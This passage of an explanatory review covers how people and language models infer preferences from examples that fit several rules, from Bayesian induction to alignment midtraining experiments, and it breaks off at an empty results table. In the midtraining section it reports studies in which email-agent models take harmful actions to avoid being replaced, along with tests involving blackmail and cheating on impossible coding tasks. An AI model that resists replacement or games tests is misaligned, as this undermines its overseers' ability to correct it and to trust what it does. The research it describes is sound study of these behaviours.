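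After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, but rated numbers that resembled 16 in some way slightly higher, such as 8 over 9 and 17 over 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0, although the examples also fit "even numbers" and "numbers under 80". After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they gave gradually lower ratings to numbers farther from the examples, with ratings dropping below 0.5 about two or three units beyond them.

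The size principle accounts for all three patterns. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and 50 even numbers up to 100. A single 16 therefore favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by a factor of about eight, but four examples favour it by a factor of about 4,800. For the third set, the closest rivals are intervals of similar size. The range 16 to 23 contains eight numbers and 15 to 24 contains ten, so four examples favour the smaller range by a factor of only 2.4. Many intervals remain plausible, and averaging over them produces a gradual decline.

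Tenenbaum compared three models with people's ratings. The full model, which used the size principle and averaged over all the rules that fit, explained 91% of the variation. Dropping the size principle reduced this to 74%, and relying only on the smallest rule that fit reduced it to 47%. In a second experiment, people learned invented words. After seeing one toy animal called a "blicket", they extended the word to a range of similar things. After seeing three Dalmatians called blickets, they mostly restricted it to Dalmatians. The full model explained 98% of the variation in this experiment.

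But size cannot be the whole explanation. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" contains only four numbers, so the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 favour it over "powers of two" by a factor of about five. People ignore this rule because it seems implausible from the start, which the model represents as a low prior probability. The experiment was also small, and its instructions described the examples as random. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) tested people's guesses about which things share a property. Their guesses followed the size principle more often when he made strong sampling explicit, but not consistently.

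### Examples chosen to teach

People who want a learner to understand them choose examples that narrow down the possible rules. Suppose the manager requires only an apology. A short, plain reply with an apology and no refund is a true example of what she likes, but it fits eight of the 16 lists. A helpful manager would instead choose a long, ornate reply with an apology and no refund, which fits only two lists, the empty one and "apologises", because it shows that she doesn't require the other features.

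Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) model this in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*. The teacher chooses examples in proportion to the probability the learner would then assign to the correct rule. The learner knows this and treats the teacher's choice as evidence. In the manager's case, the learner would give "apologises" a posterior of 1/2 after seeing the long, ornate reply and 1/8 after the short, plain one, so the manager is four times as likely to choose the long one.

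If she still offers the short, plain, apologetic reply, the learner has reason to think all three features matter. After one round of this reasoning, combined with her earlier bad mark, the rule that requires all three has a posterior probability of 0.45. That probability would be 1/3 if she picked at random from the replies she accepts, and 1/6 if the reply merely happened to arrive. If teacher and learner keep anticipating each other, the probability approaches 1.

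Shafto and colleagues tested the model with 73 students. In one task, 18 of them saw a rectangle and marked points to help someone else guess its position. After adjusting for area, 87% of the points they placed inside it were in the corners, and 97% of those outside were close to its edge. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with those points near the corners, while students who chose the points themselves, without knowing where the rectangle was, did not. The results were less consistent for one point inside and one outside, where only students who had first played the teacher drew the rectangle with the inside point near a corner.

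A second experiment independently varied how the examples were chosen and how learners believed they were chosen. Eighty-four people saw three lines and judged which other lengths belonged to the same category. Some saw lines that a previous participant had picked for teaching, and others saw random ones. Within each group, the researchers told half that a teacher had picked the lines and half that the lines were random. People who believed a teacher had picked the lines generalised more narrowly, whatever the true source. Those who held this belief but saw random lines generalised most narrowly, treating accidental gaps in the sample as deliberate.

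Learners can also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave 85 preschoolers a toy with four hidden functions. When an adult deliberately demonstrated that one tube squeaked, children then found an average of 0.72 of the other three functions. They found 1.2 when the adult seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and 1.15 with no demonstration. A child can reasonably assume that a teacher who knew of other functions would have shown them, but here that assumption led children to miss some. When the adult gave the same lesson but broke off to attend to something else, children found 1.3, presumably because they thought the adult might have had more to show.

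Real teachers also structure their examples instead of picking each one separately. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied people who used examples to teach regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. Their examples came in clusters, so a learner who treated each example as an independent draw would lose the information in their order.

### Mistaking accident for intention

A learner that doesn't know how someone chose the examples has to guess, and some wrong guesses are worse than others. Suppose the manager requires only an apology, but the first three drafts to arrive are all short, plain and apologetic. Software that correctly assumes weak sampling keeps the probability of her true rule at 1/6. Software that assumes she picked the drafts from everything she accepts lowers it to 1/90. If this second program also considers prohibitions and none of the drafts offers a refund,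 it puts the probability that she forbids refunds at 8/9 instead of 1/2, even though the refunds may be missing only because another department handles them.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves a general result about such errors. A literal person just pursues their goal, while a pedagogic person acts to inform the robot watching them. A robot is called literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes it is watching. In the paper's example, a robot watches someone take a path and infers whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a literal person takes the grass half the time and a pedagogic person always does. When the person takes the pavement, a literal robot that started at even odds puts the chance that grass is forbidden at two thirds. A pedagogic robot is certain that it is forbidden, and will be wrong if the grass was allowed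 and a literal person happened to take the pavement.

The proof compares each mismatched pair with a matched one, a literal robot and a literal person. A literal robot is, by definition, the best interpreter of a literal person, so it does at least as well with that person as a pedagogic robot would. A pedagogic person, by definition, helps a literal robot at least as much as a literal person does. A literal robot with a pedagogic person therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. This result depends heavily on the second definition, which real people may not meet, since those who try to teach can make matters worse.

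Milli and Dragan tested the result on data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which took away points. Half the tests used routes from people who were only trying to score, and half used routes from people who knew that a learner would see them. As the theory predicts, wrongly assuming that people were teaching was a worse error than wrongly assuming that they were not. The literal robot even did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. This may be because people vary in how much they teach, an explanation that the data support. Weak assumptions about the manager's intentions are therefore a sensible default for preference software, unless someone has asked her for instructive examples.

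### Priors from other people's preferences

When several rules fit the examples, other people's preferences can help the learner choose among them. The standard method is a hierarchical Bayesian model. It describes each earlier user by a set of weights, such as how much they care about price and travel time, and estimates the average weights and how they vary across users. This distribution serves as the prior for a new user and is then updated with that user's own choices.

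This requires data from people who have faced similar choices, and a new product has none. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, use a language model instead. The model reads a description of the task and, where available, of the user, and estimates trade-offs such as how much the traveller would pay to save an hour. A formula converts these estimates into the average weights of a prior, with fixed uncertainty around them.

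They tested the method on seven datasets of choices about transport, cars, beer and credit cards, with 100 test users in each. Before seeing any of a user's choices, the language model's prior predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than a prior that centred every weight on zero. The largest gains somewhat overstate the method's value, because the zero-centred prior did worse than random guessing on two datasets. On one of these, London travel choices, the language model's prior was 61.9% accurate and the zero-centred prior 21.6%, where guessing would give 25%. A hierarchical model fitted to more than a thousand other travellers reached 78.3%.

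Arcanjo and colleagues also calculated how many people a company would have to survey to match the prior. To match it on log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, the company would need between about six and 40 people. To match it on accuracy, it would need no more than about six, except on beer, where it would need about 65. Most of the prior's benefit came from what the language model knew about the task. Adding details such as age and income raised accuracy on three datasets and lowered it on the other four. On London travel, electric cars and beer, the zero-centred prior caught up in accuracy after a single observed choice.

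Other people's preferences can also show which tastes go together. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns these correlations from complete profiles of how users like questions answered. People who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so an answer about one changes the prediction about the other. After five questions, the system's responses achieved 80.8% of the possible improvement in fit to the user's preferences, where 0% is a response written with no knowledge of the user and 100% is one written with the full profile. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions achieved 68.5%. But responses based on the population's average preferences, with no questions asked, achieved 72% to 82% depending on the subject, so most of the improvement came from knowing what people generally like.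 The users were simulated, and real people would answer less consistently.

A good average score can hide consistent failure for unusual people. Suppose the company has records of 100 other managers whose rules fit the same two marks. Ninety-five require only an apology, and five require only shortness. A prior based on these records favors the right rule for 95 of them from the start. If this manager requires only shortness, the software starts by giving the wrong rule a probability of 95%. If one mark in ten is mistaken, her approval of a short reply with no apology lowers that probability only to 68%, and a second such mark lowers it to 19%. If she requires both shortness and plain words, as none of the 100 did, a prior copied directly from the records gives her rule a probability of zero, and no number of marks will raise it.

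Relying on correlations between preferences carries a similar risk. In one of Bose and colleagues' examples, a user rejects a conversational tone and the system correctly infers an interest in formal definitions. The same inference would be wrong for someone who disliked both. The system considers 15 possible preferences and asks about five, so it predicts the other ten from what similar users wanted.

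An unusual person's choices correct the prior faster when the prior is more uncertain. Language models estimated this uncertainty poorly. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked for a plausible range for each trade-off, they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the prior adapted as quickly as one with a fixed uncertainty. They also asked the same question eight times and used the spread of the answers as the uncertainty, but the answers were too similar. After six observed choices, the log-loss was 0.765, compared with 0.624 for the fixed uncertainty.

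## How language models generalise from examples that fit two rules

A language model can judge a third reply after reading the manager's two marked replies in its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. The examples influence the model's answer but don't change its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Like any learner, the model needs an inductive bias to choose among the six lists that fit her marks. Nobody has written that bias down as a set of priors, so researchers have to infer it from the model's answers. They usually write examples that fit two rules equally well and test the model on disambiguating cases, where the two rules give different answers.

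### What models and people notice first

Two early studies used this approach on models from the GPT-3 era, which are now mainly of historical interest. For AmbiBench, Tamkin and colleagues generated sentences that vary in two ways at once. "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor location, and either could be the reason for labelling it X instead of Y. The benchmark has six such features in three pairs:

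- a human or animal subject, with an indoor or outdoor location
- a religious or secular leader, with the pronoun "he" or "she"
- a proper or common noun, with or without a negation such as "is not"

In one experiment, each prompt contained two labelled sentences that differed in both the type of subject and the setting, such as a hawk in a canyon (X) and a director in a museum (Y). A third sentence, such as one about a hiker in a meadow, shared one feature with each of them. Sometimes the instructions named the feature that mattered, and sometimes they replaced it with "[category withheld]". Each model answered 720 prompts of each kind. Each human participant answered only one prompt, so they couldn't learn from earlier ones.

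When the instructions named the feature, people scored perfectly on five of the six tasks. OpenAI's two largest models trained on human feedback came close, and all the other models did poorly. When the instructions withheld the feature, people and most models scored about 50%, as expected from guessing, except on negation, where every participant was right.

The 51 participants in this condition were spread over six tasks, so only eight or nine people did each one, but the chance that eight people would all guess correctly is still only 1 in 256. They almost certainly saw "not" as the obvious difference between the sentences. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people have an inductive bias towards negation that the models lack. One plausible reason is that "not" reverses what a sentence asserts, while replacing "the student" with "Lebron James" only changes whom it is about. Anyone who always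 went by negation would get every prompt wrong when the proper noun determined the label, so the perfect score doesn't mean that people had resolved the ambiguity.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, looked for similar biases in real text. They gave two GPT-3 models 16 labelled examples on which two features agreed. For instance, the examples labelled 1 might all be positive film reviews, and those labelled 0 might all be negative restaurant reviews. They then tested the models on 1,200 items on which the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. For each feature, they calculated:

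accuracy on the feature = items the model labelled as that feature would ÷ all test items

Every test item has two possible labels, and the two features always point to different ones. The two accuracies therefore add up to 100%, and 50% on each means the model leans towards neither feature.

Both models strongly favoured sentiment, labelling reviews as positive or negative even when length, final punctuation or the presence of the word "food" explained the examples just as well. Neither model showed a clear preference on comments that could be labelled by toxicity or by a feature such as the religion they mentioned.

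The models differed on tasks that involved comparing two passages. One of these tasks is normally to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The base model, davinci, tended to go by superficial features, such as whether the sentences shared words, while text-davinci-002, the version trained on human feedback, tended to go by meaning. Si and colleagues suggest that that model's extra training may have included similar tasks.

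They don't explain where the preference for sentiment came from. A likely explanation is familiarity, because people often sort reviews into positive and negative and almost never by punctuation. This resembles Goodman's idea of entrenchment, with the training text as the record of past use. Simplicity in any ordinary sense can't explain the preference, because checking whether a review ends in an exclamation mark is much easier than judging its tone. The preference would help a user who wanted to sort reviews by sentiment, but a manager who cared about length would have to overcome it.

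### How much evidence it takes

In a second experiment, Tamkin and colleagues gave models and people up to 20 sentences, one at a time, and showed the correct label after each guess. The two features now varied independently. The first labelled sentence leaves two candidate rules, one for each feature, and each later sentence has a one in two chance of ruling one out. The chance that both rules still fit is 1 in 16 after five sentences and less than one in half a million after 20.

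They compared the results with a Bayesian oracle, a calculation of how well an ideal learner could do. The oracle guesses at random until the examples show which feature matters, and is always right after that. This standard is slightly low, because when the two remaining rules agree about the next sentence, a learner can label it correctly without knowing which rule is right. On the second sentence, a learner that used this agreement would be right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for the oracle.

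All the models still did considerably worse than the oracle. The best model, text-davinci-002, significantly outperformed the 96 human participants, who did about as well as two models without feedback training. People may have become tired or distracted over 20 sentences, so the result doesn't show that the model was better at the task in general.

Neither size nor feedback training alone was enough. Among OpenAI's models without feedback training, the largest, davinci, did worse than the much smaller curie, and feedback training made curie worse. The smaller models understood the format, since by the end they always answered X or Y, but they could not work out which feature mattered.

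Tamkin and colleagues suspected that the human feedback data had taught the large model to handle ambiguous examples. OpenAI had not released the data, so the team tested the idea by fine-tuning davinci, which means updating its weights by training it on new examples. They trained it on 272 ambiguous prompts from two of the three pairs of features and tested it on the third. The fine-tuned model caught up with text-davinci-002 on all three pairs, and seemed to do slightly better over the first eight sentences.

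A control group of models received the same kind of prompts, but with only one feature varying in each, and didn't improve. With such prompts, a model can succeed by responding to whatever changes and never has to choose between two explanations. The result shows that practice with ambiguity is enough to produce the skill, though it doesn't prove that text-davinci-002 acquired it that way.

The fine-tuned model still fell short of the oracle, and the experiments by Si and colleagues suggest one reason. They tried four ways of steering the models towards a chosen feature:

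- label words that hint at the feature, such as "short" and "long" instead of 0 and 1
- an instruction that describes the feature
- an explanation after each example, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark"
- disambiguating examples, which replaced half of the original 16

The table shows the average accuracy on the chosen feature. The "usual feature" is the one the dataset was made for, such as toxicity, and the "other feature" is an alternative, such as length. The columns for the usual feature leave out sentiment because the models already strongly favoured it.

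| Method | Usual feature, davinci | Usual feature, text-davinci-002 | Other feature, davinci | Other feature, text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | 51.4% | 66.2% | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction | 41.1% | 71.3% | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanations | 53.9% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Disambiguating examples | 52.4% | 68.5% | 65.5% | 51.6% |

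Instructions hardly affected davinci but worked well on text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow them. All four methods helped text-davinci-002 on average, but none reliably overcame a strong bias. In the sentiment tests, the model kept labelling reviews by tone even when instructions and disambiguating examples showed that punctuation was the intended rule.

The averages also hide large differences between features. The next table shows how well text-davinci-002 decided whether one sentence implies another when the researchers wanted it to use a different feature.

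| Feature wanted | No steering | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 28.7% | 95.5% | 70.7% | 76.4% | 66.0% |
| Length of second sentence | 27.3% | 22.8% | 34.1% | 53.8% | 40.1% |
| Negation in second sentence | 34.7% | 33.8% | 63.4% | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Words shared by the sentences | 39.2% | 36.0% | 35.4% | 42.3% | 51.9% |

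Label words worked almost perfectly for the type of text, where words like "government" relate to the content of the sentences. They had no effect for length, negation or shared words. Instructions worked well for negation but failed for shared words.

Most surprisingly, disambiguating examples raised the model's accuracy for negation by less than one percentage point, even though eight of the 16 examples fitted only the feature that the researchers wanted. A learner that eliminated any rule that an example contradicted would have needed only one of those eight. A learner that allowed for one mistaken label in ten would have shifted the odds towards the wanted feature by a factor of nine for each example, or about 43 million for all eight.

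Si and colleagues take such results as a sign that in-context learning works partly by recognising a familiar task and only partly by learning how examples relate to labels. If so, marking more replies for the model may do little for a manager with unusual preferences. Telling the model what she wants could work better, but only if it responds to instructions on the feature she cares about.

### Newer models and simpler rules

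Nobody appears to have repeated either study on models from 2025 or 2026, so the specific biases those studies found may not apply to current models. The closest recent work is *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), which tested two Qwen models, the larger with 235 billion parameters. The models saw two, four or eight example pairs of names, and had to infer how the names were related and complete a new pair. The examples came either from an ambiguous set or from one that identified the relationship. A company paired with its founder, for example, is ambiguous if the founder also runs the company.

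Both models were more accurate with the identifying examples, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples grew. This fits the idea that more examples help little if they all share the same ambiguity. The experiment doesn't show which relationship the models preferred when both were possible.

Other recent studies test whether models favour simpler rules. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) found that models, like people, did better on concepts with shorter logical descriptions. This could mean models favour simple rules, or only that complicated ones are harder to learn.

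*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) compared two rules more directly. GPT-4 saw labelled strings of 0s and 1s. Under the simple rule, the label was the first digit, and under the complex rule it was whichever digit was more common among three other positions. GPT-4 used the simple rule when the examples fitted both, and the complex rule when they fitted only that one. Here the examples did override its bias toward the simple rule, perhaps because neither rule was strongly associated with the material in the way that sentiment is with reviews.

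Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested models on finding a simple rule among many, which is harder than picking the simpler of two. They gave the models incomplete descriptions of worlds in which invented kinds of creature belonged to larger groups, along with observations that the missing facts would explain. The models had to propose those facts. Because the creatures were invented, the models couldn't recall an answer from their training.

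A set of proposals counted as weakly correct if it explained every observation and strongly correct if it also matched the simplest explanation. Sun and Saparov also scored the quality of each set that explained everything:

quality = average uses of each proposed fact ÷ average uses of each fact in the simplest explanation

Suppose the simplest explanation is that Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy, and all rodents are mammals, and that explaining the observations uses each fact three times. A model might replace the fact about rodents with separate facts about rats and squirrels, and add that cats are hairy. Its five facts also explain all the observations, but they are used ten times in total, an average of two each. The quality of its explanation is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67.

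Most models did well in simple worlds with one missing fact. When several facts were missing, going from one level of groups to two reduced accuracy from above 80% to below 50% in all but one of the models. Updated results include OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4, which both did better than an older open model but were still much better at finding some explanation than at finding the simplest one. In simple worlds, they explained the observations almost every time. As the worlds became more complex, the share of answers that matched the simplest explanation was lower than the share that explained the observations, and it fell faster.

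This doesn't necessarily contradict the GPT-4 result. Some errors were failures of reasoning, such as proposing that all mammals are cats when the missing fact was that all cats are mammals. In other cases, a model restated an observation as its own explanation. A model can overlook the simplest rule without preferring a more complex one, but the effect on a user may be the same. A model shown several replies that the manager likes might produce a separate rule for each without noticing that they all contain an apology.

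Even a model that always found the simplest rule would sometimes be wrong about the manager's preference. Which rule is simplest depends on the vocabulary used to state the rules, and in these tests the researchers supplied that vocabulary. The manager may also have good reasons for a complicated preference.

### Explaining the examples in advance

Developers also shape a model's general behaviour by fine-tuning it on conversations in which it behaves as they want, but these conversations may fit several underlying values. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic, tested whether documents could determine which value a model learns. They generated documents discussing a model spec, which describes how a developer's model should behave, and the reasons for its contents. They trained the model on these documents after its general training on text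 (pretraining) and before fine-tuning it on examples of good behaviour.

Li and colleagues used preferences about cheese in their demonstration. Someone who prefers cream cheese to Brie may value affordable things, may favour American things, or may simply like cream cheese. The researchers wrote two specs for the same set of cheese preferences, one explaining them by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese.

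Afterwards, the first model consistently preferred more affordable options in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture. Control models trained on the documents and general instructions, but not on the cheese conversations, showed the intended values less often than models trained on both the documents and the conversations. The researchers did four training runs to check that the pattern was not due to chance differences in training.

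The control matters because documents in favour of affordability could make a model favour cheap things without any help from cheese. To show that the documents changed the interpretation of the examples, the two kinds of training together have to achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured this extra effect as:

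extra effect = both − documents only − cheese only + neither

Suppose a model chooses the cheaper item 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 60% with documents only, 55% with cheese only and 80% with both. The extra effect is 80 − 60 − 55 + 50 = 15 percentage points. If the figure with both were 65%, the two effects would add up exactly and the extra effect would be zero.

Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could on six models. The table shows the extra effect for each value, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

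| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 (−0.083 to 0.003) | 0.160 (0.110 to 0.210) |
| Gemma | 0.115 (0.069 to 0.162) | 0.043 (0.004 to 0.081) |
| OLMo | −0.008 (−0.056 to 0.039) | 0.092 (0.049 to 0.136) |
| Qwen | −0.025 (−0.068 to 0.018) | 0.020 (−0.029 to 0.069) |
| Nemo | 0.199 (0.139 to 0.260) | 0.010 (−0.032 to 0.052) |
| Granite | 0.084 (0.039 to 0.129) | 0.062 (0.019 to 0.106) |

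Seven of the 12 intervals lie entirely above zero, one of them only barely. Only Gemma and Granite showed an extra effect for both values. On Llama, the effect appeared for pro-American values but not for affordability. The documents often changed the models' values by themselves, but they had a smaller and less consistent effect on how models interpreted the cheese preferences. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some missing data and scoring code, and they used one training run for each model, so chance or the reconstruction may explain some of the differences. The cheese experiment shows that documents can determine how a model interprets ambiguous examples, but they may not do so in a new model.

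Li and colleagues also tested the method on a more serious problem, using scenarios in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and can do something harmful to prevent it. Training on the documents and then fine-tuning on ordinary conversations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, reduced it only to 48% and 14%. But with much more of this reasoning data, the second model did about as well without the documents.

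### When a few examples favour the other rule

Baines and colleagues also built a larger test in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter, with rules such as giving work to the crew with the fewest voyages that year. Another set described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew to maximise profit. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and maximising profit meant choosing the same crew.

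When the two motives later conflicted, the documents largely determined the choice. A model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and one that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. Baines and colleagues conclude that the effect of the documents is not robust.

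For preference inference, however, switching may be the right response. The other 8,028 assignments fit both motives, so they provide no evidence for either, and all 164 that separate the motives support the same one. A learner following Bayes' rule would switch too, unless it started out almost certain or had reason to think that those 164 were mistakes. This sensitivity to a few examples is a problem for a developer whose data contains a few errors, but it helps someone trying to correct a model's wrong assumption about them.

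It also contrasts with the GPT-3 experiments, in which eight disambiguating examples out of 16 sometimes had almost no effect. The studies used different models and tasks, but fine-tuning, which changes the weights, may overcome a bias more effectively than examples in a prompt.

The fine-tuning method also affects which rule a model learns. Baines and colleagues replaced the example assignments with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own choices and receives a reward for correct ones. Following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew still earned the same reward, because both led to the same choice. The charter documents had raised charter-following by 34% with example assignments, but they raised it by only 8% with reinforcement learning. Every model trained with reinforcement learning tended to choose the cheapest crew. Comparing prices may be easier to learn than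 applying several rules in order, though the researchers didn't test that explanation.

Asking the model which rule it follows might not reveal the change. After the 164 assignments had shifted the first model towards profit, it discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before. On AmbiBench, the best models could usually label sentences correctly after 20 examples, but often failed to name the category when Tamkin and colleagues asked. A manager who asks a model to describe her preferences should therefore also check how it judges a few replies that fit only one of the rules.

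### Results from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reported a mostly negative result. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini on about 230,000 fictional stories, news articles, lectures and papers in which an AI faced a choice and acted well, with an explanation of why it avoided the alternative. They trained a second copy on documents in which the AI acted badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training.

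As expected, the model given documents about good behaviour did best on multiple-choice questions about similar fictional situations, and the model given documents about bad behaviour did worst. The difference was smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were less like the documents.

The seven chat tests covered deception, harmful advice, compliance with OpenAI's model spec and other behaviour. On five of them, the documents a model had read made little difference. The model that had read about bad behaviour did better than the one that had read about good behaviour on a test of concern for human well-being, but worse on a test involving blackmail. Both did at least as well as the third copy on every chat test, so reading about AI safety may have mattered more than the behaviour the documents described. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly on tests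 where they acted as agents, including impossible coding tasks that tempted them to cheat.

This doesn't contradict the cheese experiment, because OpenAI tested something different. Li and colleagues wrote documents about a particular spec, then fine-tuned the models on examples that the spec explained. OpenAI used stories about other AIs, and its later training contained no ambiguous examples of good behaviour for the stories to explain. Its tests also covered a much wider range of behaviour, while Li and colleagues' spec for their email agent specifically addressed self-preservation. OpenAI's result is a reason to doubt that stories about well-behaved AIs will improve behaviour in general, but OpenAI didn't test whether documents can settle the meaning of ambiguous examples.

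OpenAI's models differed in going through extensive reinforcement learning after reading the documents. This difference counts against the method's practical value because many commercial models go through the same kind of training. Baines and colleagues also found weaker effects with reinforcement learning.

Google DeepMind researchers used an approach closer to the one in the cheese experiment. They trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about a model called Gemini with certain good traits, then on conversations that demonstrated those traits. They deliberately made the tests unlike the training conversations. In one, the model acted as a therapist while another model played a client who tried to get it to confirm a delusion. In another, an automated auditor spent five turns trying to make it abandon a trait.

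The conversations improved results on every safety test. The documents helped on most, often adding to the effect of the conversations, but the researchers spent weeks getting this to work. Early versions of the model could state the traits but didn't reliably show them, and some became much less capable. The project shows that the method can work in a commercial model, but many differences in training accompanied the traits, so the project doesn't isolate how documents affect the way a model reads ambiguous examples.

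### From two rules to many

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose two rules and made sure the examples fitted both. Real examples usually fit many more rules. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that task ambiguity can involve any number of tasks, even infinitely many.

A test that compares two rules can also miss a third. Suppose researchers give a model the manager's two marked replies, then test whether it has learned "short" or "apologises" by using equal numbers of short replies without an apology and long replies with one. A model that requires both features rejects every reply. It agrees with each of the two rules half the time, so it appears to have no preference between them, even though it has learned a definite rule that the researchers did not consider. Comparing all six surviving lists two at a time would take 15 such tests, which would still cover only lists of required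 features.

In practice, developers often don't know that their examples fit a second rule. The Google researchers wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request left out something important. They wrote training examples in which it did this, and each looked reasonable. But the examples also fitted the rule "always ask", and the model began to ask for clarification even for "What is 1+1?".

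To catch such patterns earlier, the researchers had a language model look for recurring features in batches of training conversations, combine those that appeared in more than one batch, and count how often each occurred. This produces a list of unintended rules that the examples might teach, but it doesn't show which of them matter. For example, many conversations opened by validating the user's emotions, and the researchers suspected that this encouraged the model to accept delusions. Removing those conversations made such openings less common but didn't reduce how often the model confirmed delusions.

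Tamkin and colleagues created a similar coincidence in a more realistic setting. They gave text-davinci-002 two example commands that create online storage for a named person. Both people had Japanese names, and both commands put the storage in Japan. For people with other names, the model sometimes chose Japan and sometimes another region. It chose another region far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Someone reading a long command could easily miss the change of region. Adding one example with a name of a given origin, to show that the name should not affect the region, almost eliminated the problem for other names of that origin.

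These cases suggest that with real preferences, as in the two-rule experiments, a model fills in what the examples leave open according to its own biases, and the person may not notice. The size and direction of the biases found in the experiments are much less likely to carry over, since they varied between models, features and training methods even in those simple tests.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) examined the problem with more requirements, listing 60 plausible ones for three tasks, an average of 20 each. If each of 20 requirements may or may not apply, there are more than a million combinations. The study left different requirements out of the prompts and checked whether the models met them anyway. The models often did, but inconsistently, and their performance on unstated requirements was more likely to get worse after a model update.

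The models did worse when a single prompt stated every requirement, so people gain most by stating the preferences that a model would otherwise get wrong. If the software already favours polite replies, the manager can leave politeness out and ask for short replies instead.

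## Inferring one person's preferences from a few choices

To ask the manager a useful question, software has to detect that several rules still fit her marks. If it has already settled on "short", it has no reason to ask about apologies. The experiments with ambiguous examples mostly recorded which rule a model followed, which doesn't show whether the model still gave the other rule some weight. To find out, researchers need a task simple enough that they can calculate the probability of each possible preference after every choice and compare the model with those probabilities.

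### The flight task

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a task of this kind, in which a model books flights for a simulated traveller. Each conversation has five rounds:

1. The model sees three flights, each with a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price.
2. It recommends one of them.
3. The traveller says whether the recommendation was right and which flight they prefer.

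After each round, the researchers also test the model on 100 new sets of three flights, without telling it the answers.

The traveller gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A negative weight means that they prefer low values, such as a low price. Every feature runs from 0 to 1, and the traveller chooses the flight with the highest score:

score = sum of (weight × value) over the four features

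Four features with five possible weights each give 625 combinations. Leaving out the traveller who cares about nothing, there are 624 candidate rules.

Qiu and colleagues compared the models with a program they call the Bayesian Assistant. It starts with equal probabilities for all 624 rules and applies Bayes' rule after each choice. Because the simulated travellers never make mistakes, each update only removes the rules that would have led to a different choice. The program then averages the weights in the remaining rules and recommends the flight that scores highest on those averages.

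A version with only two features, price and duration, has 24 candidate rules, few enough to work through by hand. The last column of the table shows how many of the rules not yet ruled out at the start of the round would select each flight.

| Round | Flight | Price | Duration | Rules that choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 9 |
| 1 | B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8 |
| 1 | C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 7 |
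| 2 | D | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 2 | E | 0.2 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 2 | F | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |

Suppose the traveller's weights are −1 for price and −0.5 for duration. Flight A scores −0.1 − 0.35 = −0.45, B scores −1.35 and C scores −0.85, so the traveller chooses A. Nine rules fit that choice, and the probability of each rises from 1/24 to 1/9. All nine score cheaper flights higher, but four score longer flights higher, three score shorter flights higher and two give duration no weight. The average weights are −0.78 for price and 0.11 for duration.

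In the second round, the program therefore recommends E, a cheap, long flight, but the traveller chooses D. The recommendation was still sensible, since six of the nine rules ranked E first. Three rules now remain, with price and duration weights of (−1, −1), (−1, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). The average weights are −0.83 for price and −0.67 for duration. The first and last rules rank all flights identically, so no choice can separate them, and the program doesn't need to tell them apart to recommend a flight.

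### Most models stopped learning after one round

The table shows how often each assistant picked the traveller's preferred flight from three new ones. Guessing would give 33%. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
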